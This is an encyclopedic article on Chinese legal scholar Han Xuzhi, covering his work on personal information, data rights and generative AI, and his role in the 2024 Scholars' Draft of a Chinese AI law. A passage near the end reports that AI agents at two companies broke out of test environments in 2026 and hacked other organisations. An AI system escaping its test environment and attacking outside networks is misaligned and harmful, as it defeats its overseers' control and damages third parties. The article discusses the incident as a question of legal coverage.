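# Han Xuzhi (韩旭至): career and writings on data and AI law

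## Who is Han Xuzhi, and which posts are documented?

Han Xuzhi (韩旭至; Han is the family name) is a Chinese legal scholar who writes on personal information, data and artificial intelligence. In 2024 Han was an associate professor at East China University of Political Science and Law (ECUPL) in Shanghai and vice dean of the university's Digital Rule of Law Institute.

Han's work is worth reading mainly because it comes close to lawmaking. In March 2024, Han and six other experts published the Scholars' Draft, an unofficial text for a national AI law. Two months later, Han published a short essay on which activities such a law should govern and which it should exempt. Han has also written on generative AI and on the allocation of data rights (数据确权), the question of who, if anyone, should hold legal rights in data.

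### Posts and dates

Two documents, less than two months apart, record Han's position. The earlier is the Scholars' Draft, which appeared on 16 March 2024. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it into English that May as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024). Its list of drafters identifies Han as an associate professor at ECUPL. The seven drafters were three full professors, three associate professors including Han, and a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

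The other document, which adds a vice deanship, is *人工智能法* by Yang (杨), Zhang (张) and colleagues (2024), a symposium on whether China needs an AI law and could write one. The social sciences journal of Beihang University in Beijing published it in May 2024. Han wrote the contribution on scope of application and signed it as vice dean (副院长) of the Digital Rule of Law Institute (数字法治研究院) and associate professor at ECUPL. The journal received the manuscript on 8 May 2024, which is the latest firm date for either title.

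副院长 could equally be translated as "deputy director", since 院长 can mean either the dean of a faculty or the head of a research institute. Either way, Han was a deputy. Associate professor (副教授) is likewise one step below the top academic rank. Neither document gives Han's degrees, doctoral university, first post or dates of promotion, and Han's titles may have changed since May 2024.

ECUPL is one of the first specialist universities for law and politics that the People's Republic set up. According to *苏州河畔百年钟声见证中国法治教育变迁* (法治日报 (Legal Daily), 2026), the authorities in East China approved the new college in 1952 on the former campus of St John's University in Shanghai, and it absorbed the law and politics departments of Fudan and Nanjing universities, among others.

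### The Digital Rule of Law Institute

"Digital rule of law" (数字法治) has more than one meaning in Chinese scholarship. In *The Basic Principles and Practical Approach of Digital Rule of Law*, Qian, Kang and Shen base the concept on measurement, because digital records let researchers quantify how well the rule of law works, which used to be an abstract matter. A wider usage covers both the law that governs digital technology and the use of that technology by courts, prosecutors and government offices. Song (宋) and Zhao (赵), two researchers at Shandong University, use the wider sense throughout their survey of the field, *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓（2018-2023）* (2024).

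Many Chinese universities now have a body of this kind. Song and Zhao mention institutes for the "future", "internet", "digital" and "data" rule of law, as well as schools of AI law. Universities founded them so that research would not depend on individual scholars alone. The institutes take on large research projects and study problems that the courts need solved. It is hard to say whether the ECUPL institute fits that pattern, because neither of the 2024 documents describes its programme or names its head.

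On 16 March 2024 the institute posted the Scholars' Draft on its official account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app that organisations also use for publishing, and CSET's translators worked from that post. Han, however, was the only drafter from ECUPL. In the symposium by Yang and colleagues, Zheng Zhifeng, a drafter from Southwest University of Political Science and Law, describes the draft as the joint work of seven institutions, naming China University of Political Science and Law first.

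### Digital law as a field

Digital law (数字法学) is the Chinese name for legal scholarship on data, algorithms, platforms and AI. Publications multiplied from 2017 onwards. In Song and Zhao's account, scholars first wrote about "smart courts", with electronic case files, online dispute resolution and software that finds similar cases for a judge, as judicial reform coincided with the spread of digital technology. They then turned to privacy, personal information, platforms, algorithms and cybercrime while China was compiling its Civil Code and drafting the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL). In 2019, a plenary meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee named data as a factor of production whose contributors should share in the income. Scholars then began to ask who holds rights in data, how firms may trade it and when it may cross borders. After ChatGPT's release, they also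 wrote about generative AI.

These waves overlap, since the PIPL took effect two years after the plenum that opens the third, but they still help to place Han's work. Personal information belongs to the second wave, and data rights and generative AI belong to the third.

Civil lawyers were the first to concentrate on the field. They asked whether heirs can inherit virtual property, who pays when a self-driving car causes harm, and how meaningful consent to data collection is when one party is a large platform. Criminal lawyers took up telecoms fraud and offences against personal information. Administrative lawyers studied platforms that exercise a kind of private power, and labour lawyers studied people who work under an algorithm's direction. A general AI law would involve most of these subjects, which is partly why it is hard to write. Zheng points out in the symposium that such a law would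 span public and private law, and that scholars do not yet agree on its basic categories.

The state has encouraged the study of digital law. Li (2023), in *Implementing Rule of Law Concept in the Digital Sphere*, describes a favourable policy climate for training lawyers who understand AI, big data or cloud computing. An official opinion on legal education recognises digital law as an emerging discipline but does not settle how it relates to law proper. Most researchers treat it as a part of law. Ma Changshan, one of the field's leading theorists, goes further and argues that digital law is modern law upgraded for a digital age, rather than a supplement to it or a new branch of it.

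Some scholars doubt that AI law raises much that is new. The best-known attack came in 2019 from Liu Yanhong, who called AI law scholarship anti-intellectual. Liu argued that AI does not change the basic doctrines of law, and that the only real difficulty is applying existing knowledge in new settings. Song and Zhao concede much of this. They write that some authors relabel technical problems as legal ones or import computing terms directly into law, that the work tends to follow whatever is topical, and that there is a shortage of systematic textbooks.

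In *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學* (2026), an article on how law journals should treat digital law, Sun (孫) counts the field among the fastest-growing legal disciplines of recent years but reports that critics still call it anti-intellectual and hypothetical. That criticism seems strongest against grand theory. It has less force against work on the wording of statutes, where an author has to say who owes which duty to whom, and much of Han's important work is of this kind.

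### The law in the background

China's Civil Code, in force since January 2021, covers personal information alongside privacy in its book on personality rights. It lets people consult and copy the information that others hold about them and have errors corrected. It covers data in general in much less detail. Wang (王) explains in *数据何以确权* (2023) that Article 127 does little more than state that the law protects data. Wang reads the article as recognizing interests in data as a type of civil right, but adds that no national statute defines them. Wang wants a law that protects the people and firms that data comes from and gives those who process it a property right to hold, use, profit from and dispose of it.

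The dispute over the allocation of data rights is about that gap, and it has spread beyond civil law. Cheng (程) argues in *数据确权的宪法之维* (2025) that the question is also constitutional, because different branches of law bring conflicting values to it and government bodies have their own interests in the data. Cheng is a professor at ECUPL's institute for foreign-related rule of law, which is separate from Han's institute, so at least two parts of the university are working on these questions.

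The PIPL, China's general statute on handling personal information, took effect on 1 November 2021, according to a law-firm note on digital identity by Xia (夏), Quan (权) and colleagues. It covers information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, but not anonymised information. Article 62 has the national cyberspace authority coordinate the other departments involved. Article 72 exempts people who handle information for personal or family affairs. Han later used this exemption as a model for an AI law.

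The statute came into force very quickly. Yang Jian (杨建), in *认真对待个人信息保护的社会结构* (2022), takes this as a sign of how much was at stake for the country in political competition between major states and long-term economic gains, as well as in individual rights. Yang worries that AI has shifted power towards technology companies and governments, and that both must win back public trust. The statute is also hard to apply. Song and Zhao observe that interests in personal information vary with context and from person to person, so a court cannot decide a case from the text alone.

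The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Generative AI Measures) took effect two years later, on 15 August 2023. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons (金杜律师事务所), in *人工智能的法律探究* (2024), describes them as China's first dedicated legislation on generative AI, with compliance duties for both providers and users. By the time of the firm's report, the Beijing Internet Court had decided a first case on whether AI output can attract copyright, and the Guangzhou Internet Court had decided a first case on a provider's liability for infringing intellectual property.

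The Measures rest on grading risks, holding platforms responsible and making algorithms transparent. Qin (秦), in *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径* (2024), objects that this approach dates from an earlier kind of AI. Large models serve many purposes, and one company often builds its product on a model that another company trained. Cheng Ying, the engineer among the drafters of the Scholars' Draft, makes the related complaint in the Beihang symposium that current rules tend to put liability on the service provider, who may have little control over the underlying technology.

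The Measures are also limited to services, which Han attributes to the cyberspace authority's narrow remit, so they leave out products such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who presents the rival Model AI Law in the same symposium, adds that China's existing AI rules rank too low in the legal hierarchy to have more than a limited effect. A statute could reach further, but its drafters would first have to decide its scope.

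## What has Han argued about personal information, data and generative AI?

Han's journal articles include one from 2021 on notice and consent, the rule that organisations must tell people what they will do with their personal information and get their agreement, and another on the allocation of data rights. Han's documented argument on generative AI is a brief point about the scope of the Generative AI Measures, made in the 2024 symposium essay. In all three cases, Han joined a dispute that other scholars had already begun.

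### Notice and consent

Han's article *个人信息保护中告知同意的困境与出路* ("The predicament of notice and consent in personal information protection, and the way out") appeared in the first issue of the law journal 经贸法律评论 for 2021. According to its subtitle, the article comments on the relevant clauses of the draft PIPL. The legislature passed the law that August, so the wording could still change when Han was writing.

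Consent requirements can burden both users and companies without protecting either. Wang Qinghua (汪庆华), in *个人信息权的体系化解释* (2022), explains that consent should be informed, free and unambiguous. In practice, people who need a dominant app have no real choice, and its privacy policy is so long that they tap "agree" without thinking. Zhou Hanhua (周汉华), in *个人信息保护的法律定位* (2020), adds that consent procedures also raise companies' costs and slow the flow of data.

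One response is to ask for better consent. The PIPL does this for sensitive personal information, which includes biometric, medical and financial data, a person's movements, and anything about a child under 14. An organisation must obtain separate consent to handle such information, and may handle it only for a specific purpose, where there is sufficient need, and with protective measures in place.

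Another response is to change the purpose of consent. Wang Qinghua cites Han's article for the view that informed consent is a public-law institution as well as an agreement between private parties. Under a purely private agreement, a tap on "agree" would settle most questions between a user and a company. If consent is also part of public law, a regulator has its own reason to check whether the notice was adequate, even when every user agreed and nobody complained.

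Wang cites Han only for that general position. Wang then argues that the whole right to personal information belongs to public law, which doesn't follow from the point about consent. Someone could accept that regulators should police consent and still think the underlying right is private.

### A private right or public regulation?

Most Chinese civil lawyers have treated control over personal information as a personality right, like the rights to one's name, likeness and privacy. A prominent example is Wang Liming, who also wants a property right for data processors. According to Zhou Hanhua, Wang argued that personal information could be adequately protected only if it was recognised as a right. On this view, the PIPL is a specialised branch of civil law.

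Zhou, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks this is a category mistake. Privacy is an old civil right, whereas data protection arose in response to computers. The German state of Hesse passed the first data protection statute in 1970, and Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. By 2000 the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights listed privacy and data protection in separate articles.

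Zhou also points to oddities in the draft Civil Code. The drafters gave people a *right* in their name, which often doesn't identify one person, but only a weaker "interest" in biometric data, which usually does. They also imposed duties on "any organisation or individual", as is normal for personality rights. Taken literally, these duties would cover ordinary social life, because everyone who meets a stranger gathers information about them and may pass on an impression. Data protection laws elsewhere apply to a narrower group. California's consumer privacy statute, as Zhou describes it, applied to businesses with more than $25 million in annual turnover, those that traded or shared personal information on a large scale, and those that earned over half their revenue from selling it.

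These points show that the draft was untidy, but not that the right should be kept out of private law. The drafters could have upgraded biometric data to a full right and limited the duties to organisations that process data. Zhou's argument about remedies is much stronger. To win damages, a person normally has to prove harm, and unlawful processing often causes none that any one person can demonstrate. A regulator enforcing a public duty has to show only that the organisation broke it. Public law can also stop misuse before it happens, and it gives people a claim against government bodies, against which Zhou considers civil liability especially weak.

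Wang Qinghua reaches a similar conclusion from the constitution. At the third reading, the legislature added to Article 1 of the PIPL a statement that the law is based on the constitution. Its spokesperson cited human rights, personal dignity and the freedom and secrecy of correspondence. Wang reads this as evidence that the statute belongs to public law and doesn't derive from the Civil Code. The wording alone isn't enough to show this, since Article 1 of the Civil Code contains the same phrase. Wang argues more persuasively that platforms are far better than individuals at collecting and processing information and have far more social influence, so an individual's right to refuse or complain will often be too weak without state support.

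Wang still gives private law a large role. If an organisation rejects a person's request to see or delete their personal information, that person can sue under Article 50 of the PIPL. The case is administrative if the defendant is a state body and civil if it is a platform. Claims for damages still rely on the Civil Code's general liability rules. The classification matters most in practice when the PIPL and the Civil Code conflict, in which case both Wang and Zhou would apply the PIPL first.

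Zhu Zhen (朱振), in *捍卫权利模式* (2022), defends individual rights against a different objection. Critics say that a right to personal information gives each person exclusive control over something that society and commerce need to share. Zhu answers that there are many public interests, and some support individual rights. A bare entitlement to "protection" puts a duty on the state without making clear to whom the state owes it. A right makes that clear, and Zhu thinks that dignity and freedom depend on it. Zhu still wants the statute to consist mainly of duties and prohibitions, which is close to what Zhou wants in practice.

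Han's point about consent best fits a mixed position, because Wang cites Han for the proposition that the private agreement remains but also has a public function.

### How widely to read "identifiable"

Organisations need consent only for personal information, so defining it broadly makes the consent problem worse. Each new kind of data the definition covers can add another notice that people don't read.

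The Civil Code covers information that can identify a particular person, alone or in combination with other information. The PIPL is wider and covers information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Wang Qinghua accepts the wider wording and would have regulators grade information by risk. Cheng Xiao (程啸), a professor at Tsinghua University, worries in *个人信息范围的界定与要件判断* (2024) that the PIPL could become a law about everything. Cheng would require information both to relate to a person and to identify them. To decide whether it relates to someone, Cheng looks at its content, purpose and result, and at whether it has some causal link to that person's rights and interests. To decide whether it identifies someone, Cheng would limit whose ability to identify the person counts and which methods they could use.

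Others would go further. In *个人信息保护中的"识别"要素研究* (2020), written before the PIPL existed, Cheng Deli (程德理) and Zhao Lili (赵丽丽) proposed a narrow test based on whether the information in fact connects to a specific person. In *论个人信息中可识别要素的判断标准* (2023), Liu Zongsheng (刘宗胜) and Zhang Yi (张毅) would count only information that establishes who someone is. They would require at least two identifiers, one of which must have a social meaning.

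Liu and Zhang begin with the case of Guo Changcheng, who repeatedly received financial advertisements by text without having agreed to them and sued the company that provided the messaging service. The Haidian District Court in Beijing found that the sender, another company, held the phone numbers and wrote the messages. The court also ruled that a phone number alone could not reveal its user's identity. Liu and Zhang report that courts have disagreed about the same kind of information in similar cases.

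The choice of test would matter, for example, if a shop camera recognised a returning customer and software then estimated the customer's mood and spending power.

In the recognition step, the system compares the customer's face with the many in the shop's records, and the customer may not notice. This differs from the face verification described in Zhong Lun's *Analysis of Regulatory Requirements and Key Points of Compliance in Face Recognition*, a law firm's guide that draws on a 2021 draft national standard. Verification compares a face with one stored record, as at an airport, where travellers usually know it is happening. If the shop's system finds a loyalty account with a name and phone number, the result is personal information under any of these tests. The face data is also sensitive, so the shop needs separate consent, and a small sign at the door would probably not be enough.

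The estimates are harder to classify. A label such as "irritable" or "likely to spend 500 yuan" does not identify anyone by itself, but once the software attaches it to the customer's account, it relates to an identified person and the PIPL covers it. Cheng Xiao's stricter test would probably cover it too, since both elements are present.

Now suppose the shop never matches faces to accounts. The camera estimates each customer's mood and wealth, alerts the staff and stores nothing. Liu and Zhang's test would probably not count this as personal information, because nobody has established who the customer is. Under Cheng Xiao's test, the answer would depend on who could identify the customer and how. Yet staff might ignore people whom the software rates as poor. A narrow definition spares businesses many pointless notices, but it can leave such treatment outside the PIPL.

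Zhou offers another way to limit the law's scope, by restricting who owes the duties. Another shopper may look at the customer and remember the encounter without breaking any data protection rule. The shop that runs the camera is in a different position because it systematically processes information.

Consent to a face scan also does little to control what happens later. Hu Ling (胡凌), in *刷脸* (2021), argues that lawyers should look beyond the scan itself. Hu treats face scanning as a legal identity system, in which a face opens an account and so connects a person to the information linked to it. Hu's main concerns include the automatic merging of that information and its use to discriminate. A customer who agrees to a scan may not know which records it will combine.

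If the software also sets the customer's price, Article 24 of the PIPL becomes relevant, because it lets people refuse certain fully automated decisions. In *完全自动化决策拒绝权之正当性及其实现路径* (2022), Wang Yuan (王苑) compares this right with EU law, which generally prohibits such decisions but allows exceptions, and relies on keeping a "human in the loop". Wang sees human involvement as the organisation's duty rather than the individual's right, partly because this makes it clearer who is responsible.

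That reading has a practical advantage, because a duty to involve a human applies whether or not anyone objects. Customers can refuse a decision only if they know about it, and a price on a screen rarely comes with an explanation. The right to refuse thus has some of the same weakness as consent. The same question arises with Article 35 of the Scholars' Draft, where Han and the other drafters included a right to refuse.

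### The allocation of data rights

Han's other article, *数据确权的困境及破解之道* ("The predicament of allocating data rights, and how to resolve it"), includes a comprehensive survey of the many new rights scholars have proposed for data. After China adopted a national big data strategy in 2015, many scholars came to see unclear ownership as the main obstacle to a digital economy. In 2017 Long Weiqiu proposed a new type of property right in data. In 2020 Shen Weixing proposed a usufruct, a right to use something and profit from it without owning it. Most proposals favoured companies, though some gave rights to individuals.

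Wang Liming's main argument for allocation is that companies will put more work into collecting and organising data if the law protects the result. Clear rights should also make data easier to trade. In Wang's view, competition law, intellectual property law and the PIPL each protect only part of what matters. A property right would let a data processor demand that others stop interfering, without fitting the complaint into one of those statutes.

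One argument against property rights in data is that many people can contribute to a single dataset. A navigation company's traffic data may come from drivers, phone makers, taxi firms and a city's road sensors. If each had a property right, each could veto a new use, and the data might go unused even though nearly everyone would gain from sharing it. Economists call this the tragedy of the anticommons. One alternative is a liability rule, under which others may use the data but must pay for any harm they cause.

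Wang's proposal reduces this problem by giving the main economic rights to the processor, but doesn't remove it, because Wang also wants to protect the prior interests of the people and firms that supplied the data. National policy has moved in another direction. It uses the term "data property rights" (数据产权) but plays down ownership and focuses on the circulation of rights to *use* data.

The title suggests that Han finds the allocation of rights difficult but still expects to solve it. The article on consent likewise moves from a predicament to a way out. In both cases, Han seems to want to repair a legal institution that other scholars at the time doubted could work at all.

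### Generative AI

Han objects that the Generative AI Measures cover only services, while Qin objects to how they divide responsibility when one company builds on another's model.

The two objections call for different remedies. If a hospital used a robot whose software ran on another company's language model, a statute that covered products would apply to the robot, which would answer Han's objection. Wider coverage alone would not answer Qin's, because if the robot gave a dangerous instruction, someone would still have to decide whether the model's developer, the robot's maker or the hospital was at fault.

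Some scholars have suggested that AI systems might one day be legally responsible for their own actions. *生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成* (2024) argues this for criminal law. It classes ChatGPT and similar systems as weak AI but argues that lacking a human body, life or a brain need not rule out criminal responsibility. It also argues that it doesn't matter if existing punishments don't suit a machine, since the law could change. It then suggests that generative AI may be subject to moral as well as natural laws, and infers that it may have free will. This last step is much the weakest, because showing that a brain may not be necessary for free will gives no reason to think that a language model has it.

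Li Ling (李凌), Bai Shuoyang (白硕扬) and Xiong Siqi (熊思琪) reject legal personhood for generative AI in *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析* (2025). They criticize both sides of the debate for arguing mostly about what would be useful without asking what makes something a subject or a person. They draw on the history of those ideas to conclude that only humans have personal dignity and can bear moral and legal responsibility. Cheng and Gong also start from human needs and values in *A Logical Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence Governance on the Path of Humanism*, but they are more willing to describe advanced models as a new kind of intelligent entity that may stand in opposition to humanity as a whole.

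Lawmakers can assign responsibility without settling any of this. The Scholars' Draft places its duties on developers, providers and users.

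## What did Han contribute to the proposal for a Chinese AI law?

Han contributed to the Scholars' Draft and wrote a signed essay on the scope of an AI law. The essay is the better guide to Han's own views because the draft is joint work, and the drafters did not say who wrote which articles, either in the text or in their later commentary.

### The Scholars' Draft

Zhang Linghan (China University of Political Science and Law) is listed first among the drafters. The others are Yang Jianjun (Northwest University of Political Science and Law), Cheng Ying (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology), Zhao Jingwu (Beihang University), Han, Zheng Zhifeng (Southwest University of Political Science and Law) and Xu Xiaoben (Zhongnan University of Economics and Law). Their text of 16 March 2024 has no legal force, though it is laid out like a finished statute, with 96 articles in nine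 chapters and a blank for the date of entry into force. CSET's introduction to the translation calls it "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law", which a reader could easily take to mean a government bill.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues write in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* that the State Council's own legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law for submission to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. They add that experts had substantially shaped the PIPL, so the proposal's drafters had some reason to hope that officials would read their text.

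Much of the draft is about helping the industry. The state would coordinate computing power, open up public data and favour safe AI products in government purchasing. Article 24 of the text by Zhang and colleagues offers the most concrete help, letting developers train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment. The use would have to differ from the material's original purpose, leave its normal use unaffected and not unreasonably harm the owner, and the developer would have to mark the source conspicuously. In the Beihang symposium, Zhang Linghan defends the emphasis on growth by describing China as a leading country that is still catching up, and says the law should leave companies some room for error.

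A separate chapter protects users. Under Article 35, they could refuse or stop using AI unless it was part of a product's basic functions. Anyone whose interests an AI product might significantly affect could ask the provider for an explanation, reject a decision made by AI alone and have it made again with human involvement. All of these requests go to the provider, which is awkward if a bank turns down a loan using software it bought from another company, because the bank made the decision but the draft defines it as a user.

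The draft places the heaviest duties on developers and providers of critical AI. This category covers AI in critical information infrastructure, AI that significantly affects a person's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models (large models on which others build products) that reach a certain level of computing power, parameters and scale of use. The draft gives no figures for that level. Developers and providers of critical AI would have to set up a security management body, name a responsible person, assess risks at least once a year and keep an emergency plan. A provider of critical AI would also have to pay for damage unless it could prove that it was not at fault, whereas a provider of ordinary AI would pay if it had failed in its duties under the law. For serious violations, regulators could fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

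### Han's essay on scope

Han's essay, 人工智能法的调整范围 ("The scope of an AI law"), appeared in the May 2024 symposium by Yang and colleagues, to which every drafter except Xu contributed. Han calls scope one of the most important questions for the law and argues that lawmakers must state both what the law covers and what it excludes.

Han argues that because the law is meant both to promote AI and to control its risks, it should cover every stage from development through provision to use. Coverage under the EU's AI Act depends instead on whether a system is placed on the market or put into service. Han considers this a condition that belongs to product liability, the law on who pays for defective products, and sees no reason to apply it to the regulation of innovation. China's statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information already govern entire processes, as do its trial rules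 on ethics review in science.

Han would also apply the law to any activity abroad that may affect China's national security, its public interest or the rights of people and organisations in China. Han points out that the EU's AI Act has a comparable clause for systems whose output is used in the EU. Han's version is broader, since a foreign developer could come under Chinese law even if nobody in China used its product.

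Computer scientists often describe AI as the simulation of intelligent human behaviour, but Han worries that this definition would cover many ordinary automated systems. Han therefore proposes defining AI by purpose, behaviour and use. Han's definition covers technology that, for special or general purposes, uses computers to simulate intelligent human behaviour in order to predict, recommend, decide or generate content.

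This is only a small improvement. Every system has either a special or a general purpose, so the first element excludes nothing. The list of uses excludes more, but plenty of conventional software also makes recommendations or decisions. A program that rejects every loan application below a fixed income could arguably qualify. Wang and colleagues adopt a definition close to the EU's, which requires the system to operate with some autonomy. "Autonomy" is vague too, but it at least gives a court a reason to exclude the loan program.

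Han then argues that the law must regulate the development, provision and use of AI products and services, not the technology itself, because law can regulate only what people do. Han's criticism of the Generative AI Measures is based on this distinction. Han also opposes dividing the law into rules on algorithms, computing power and data, because that would obscure the law's overall purpose and create overlap with existing internet law.

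Much of this closely matches the joint draft. Han's final formula for scope is almost the same as Article 2, the definition is almost the same as Article 94, and a passage on open-source communities follows Article 19. Han evidently still stood by the text in May. The resemblance doesn't show who first wrote those articles, since Han may have been restating a colleague's wording. The draft also differs from Han's scheme in places. Article 16, for instance, would let provincial authorities appoint a new operator for a failing computing facility, which regulates computing power rather than an AI product or service.

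### The four exemptions

Han would exempt four kinds of activity.

Han argues that the law should exclude pure scientific research and cover development only when its aim is to provide a product. Another scholar, Hou Dongde, had proposed that the law govern research and development together. Han objects that many university laboratories would then have to carry out risk assessments and meet data-quality duties, which would slow down science. Under Han's approach, regulators may examine how a developer made something if the result eventually goes to third parties or the public, but not if the work stays research and produces no product or service.

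Han would also exempt people who provide open-source AI for free. They have little practical control over what others do with a model once it is public, and Han thinks extra duties would damage an important part of the industry.

Han would exclude personal and household use from the AI law and leave it to the Civil Code, citing the precedent of Article 72 of the PIPL and a similar exclusion in the EU's act. Smart devices are common in homes, and people can train large models to suit their own needs. Han wants the AI law to concentrate on relationships in which one side has much greater digital capability than the other.

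The last exemption is for military AI. Han argues that armed forces could not fully perform the law's duties, and certainly could not report to civilian regulators or accept their supervision. Han proposes writing separate rules for military AI.

Article 95 of the Scholars' Draft has the same four exemptions, and makes the Central Military Commission responsible for regulating military AI, but it structures the exemptions differently. Han excludes research from *development*, free open-source release from *provision*, and household use from *use*. Article 95 exempts "free and open-source AI" from the law without specifying which activity it means.

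If a recruitment firm downloads a free model and uses it to reject job applicants, Han's version of the law would exempt whoever released the model but still govern the firm. A literal reading of Article 95 might exempt the firm as well.

The drafters probably didn't intend that. Article 90 makes those who build on a foundation model, or use the resulting AI, legally responsible for violations. The foundation model's provider shares liability if it knew or should have known about illegal use and failed to act, unless the model is open-source. If the law never applied to free open-source AI, that exception would matter only for open-source models that someone charges for. Han's essay avoids this problem, so a legislature that wanted these exemptions would do better to use its wording than the draft's.

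Household use raises a similar difficulty. A person who asks a chatbot for help at home is using AI for personal affairs, but surely the chatbot's provider should still owe that person the rights in the users' chapter. Under Han's version it does, because the law still covers providing AI. Han's reason for exempting personal use may weaken with time, because a private person running a very capable model is not obviously the weaker party and could do a lot of harm to strangers without any commercial motive.

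### Would a powerful open model escape?

Under the draft's text, a free open-source model would probably be exempt even if it counted as critical AI. A large enough foundation model can count as critical AI under Article 50, but Article 95 exempts free open-source AI from the whole law, and nothing in the critical AI rules overrides that. In the symposium, Zhang Linghan presents the exemption and the critical AI rules as parts of one design, which eases the burden on researchers and open-source developers while concentrating supervision on critical AI. The draft does not explicitly address models that are both open-source and critical.

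This matters in China because DeepSeek and Moonshot have both published large models for anyone to download. In July 2026 a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's planning agency, said that these and other domestic companies had released models with around a trillion parameters, as IT之家 (2026) reported in *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程*. If a company also sold access to such a model through its own website, the law would cover the paid service, but the company might owe no duties for the free download, even though the download is much harder to withdraw.

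Han's argument about control is a good reason not to hold the original developer liable for every later misuse, but a much weaker reason to excuse the developer from testing the model before release. Until publication, the developer has complete control and can still decide not to publish, but nobody can recall the copies afterwards. So it would make sense to keep Han's exemption from liability but require a risk assessment before anyone releases an open model above some threshold of capability. Small projects would remain free of the burden that Han fears.

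In the symposium, Cheng Ying also favours exempting open-source models from liability, but notes a possible precedent in a US executive order, then in force, that required disclosure only for models more capable than GPT-4. A similar threshold would have exempted almost every open-source developer in 2024, but lawmakers would have to keep raising it or it would soon cover ordinary models.

### What about a system that never leaves the laboratory?

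Han's essay has two criteria for what counts as research, and they can conflict. One is the developer's aim, and the other is whether the product eventually reaches someone else. Suppose a company trains a model for sale, tests it for six months and then abandons it as too dangerous. Judged by the company's aim, this was product development and the law covered it from the start. But it may have been only research under the second criterion, because the model never reached anyone else, and a regulator could not have known which it was during the six months of testing.

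The destination test also brings back much of the EU condition that Han rejects, because the law would then cover developers only if their products are released to the public. The aim test fits the rest of Han's essay better and would still protect a university laboratory with nothing to sell. A model that a company builds only for its own staff would remain a hard case under either test.

The draft doesn't settle the matter. Article 95 exempts "AI scientific research activities" without Han's word "pure" or any test of purpose, so a company could try to describe its internal experiments as science. If that failed, the critical AI rules would help, because they require developers to assess risks every year whether or not they have released anything. But a model that hardly anyone uses might never count as critical, because scale of use is one of the criteria for foundation models. Article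 77 would also require developers of general AI, meaning AI with broad cognitive abilities, to assess safety regularly and report the results. The ordinary risk assessment in Article 42 is less useful, since it is due only before a company provides a product.

The EU already faces this problem. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the EU is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents at both companies broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organisations. The EU's act exempts research, but people familiar with the matter said the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. Legal experts have questioned whether the act covers them, because both happened during tests.

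Han's aim test would probably cover similar incidents if the developer meant to sell the models, and Han's rule on foreign conduct could apply if the agents hacked an organisation in China. The exemption for university research could stay, but it seems hard to defend for experiments in which an AI system can reach outside networks, because the risk to other people then has little to do with whether the developer calls the work science.

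### The Model AI Law

The rival Model AI Law would deal with both cases through licences. Its drafters, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published version 1.0 in August 2023, version 2.0 in April 2024 and version 3.0 in June 2025. Zhou Hui explains in the symposium that version 2.0 would require developers and providers to get a licence before undertaking any risky activity on a "negative list". A dangerous model could therefore need a licence while still in the laboratory. Providers outside the list would have to file with the regulator only once they had enough users, and developers outside it would not have to file at all. Free open-source providers would get reduced liability under certain conditions rather than a general exemption. Version 3.0 keeps the list and adds a "safe harbour" from some liability for generative AI, according to Zhou, Cao and colleagues in *The Model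 Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*. Wang and colleagues see the Scholars' Draft as friendlier to innovation because its heavier duties begin only after regulators designate a system as critical. This helps start-ups, but a regulator has to notice a dangerous system first, whereas a licensing rule requires the developer to apply. The weakness of the negative list is that someone must foresee which activities belong on it.

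### Chinese AI legislation in late 2026

China still has no general AI law. On 3 November 2026 an NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, along with laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, as Caixin (2026) reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*. The justice minister had already said in March that research on AI legislation would speed up in 2026, and in July the NDRC's spokesman said the same about the AI law itself, according to 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*.

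Scholars are still proposing texts and arguing about timing. Zhejiang University produced its own draft AI law in October 2026. Shi Jianzhong, a vice president of China University of Political Science and Law, had called for progress on legislation in December 2025, according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025). Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin, legal scholars interviewed in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), would move more slowly, regulating particular sectors first and passing a comprehensive law once conditions are ready, because risks differ too much between industries for general rules to be precise. Local governments are meanwhile passing AI rules that the magazine Outlook (瞭望) treats as trials for later regulation of AI safety in *AI立法地方探路* (2026).

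The sector-by-sector approach is moving faster. In August 2026 the national legislature began reviewing an amendment to the Road Traffic Safety Law that would add a chapter on autonomous vehicles. The chapter covers when they may use public roads, how to handle their traffic violations and how to insure them, according to Xinhua's *China reviews road safety law amendment with new autonomous driving rules* (2026). Han wanted an AI law to cover self-driving cars, but they may well have their own national rules before China has a general AI law.
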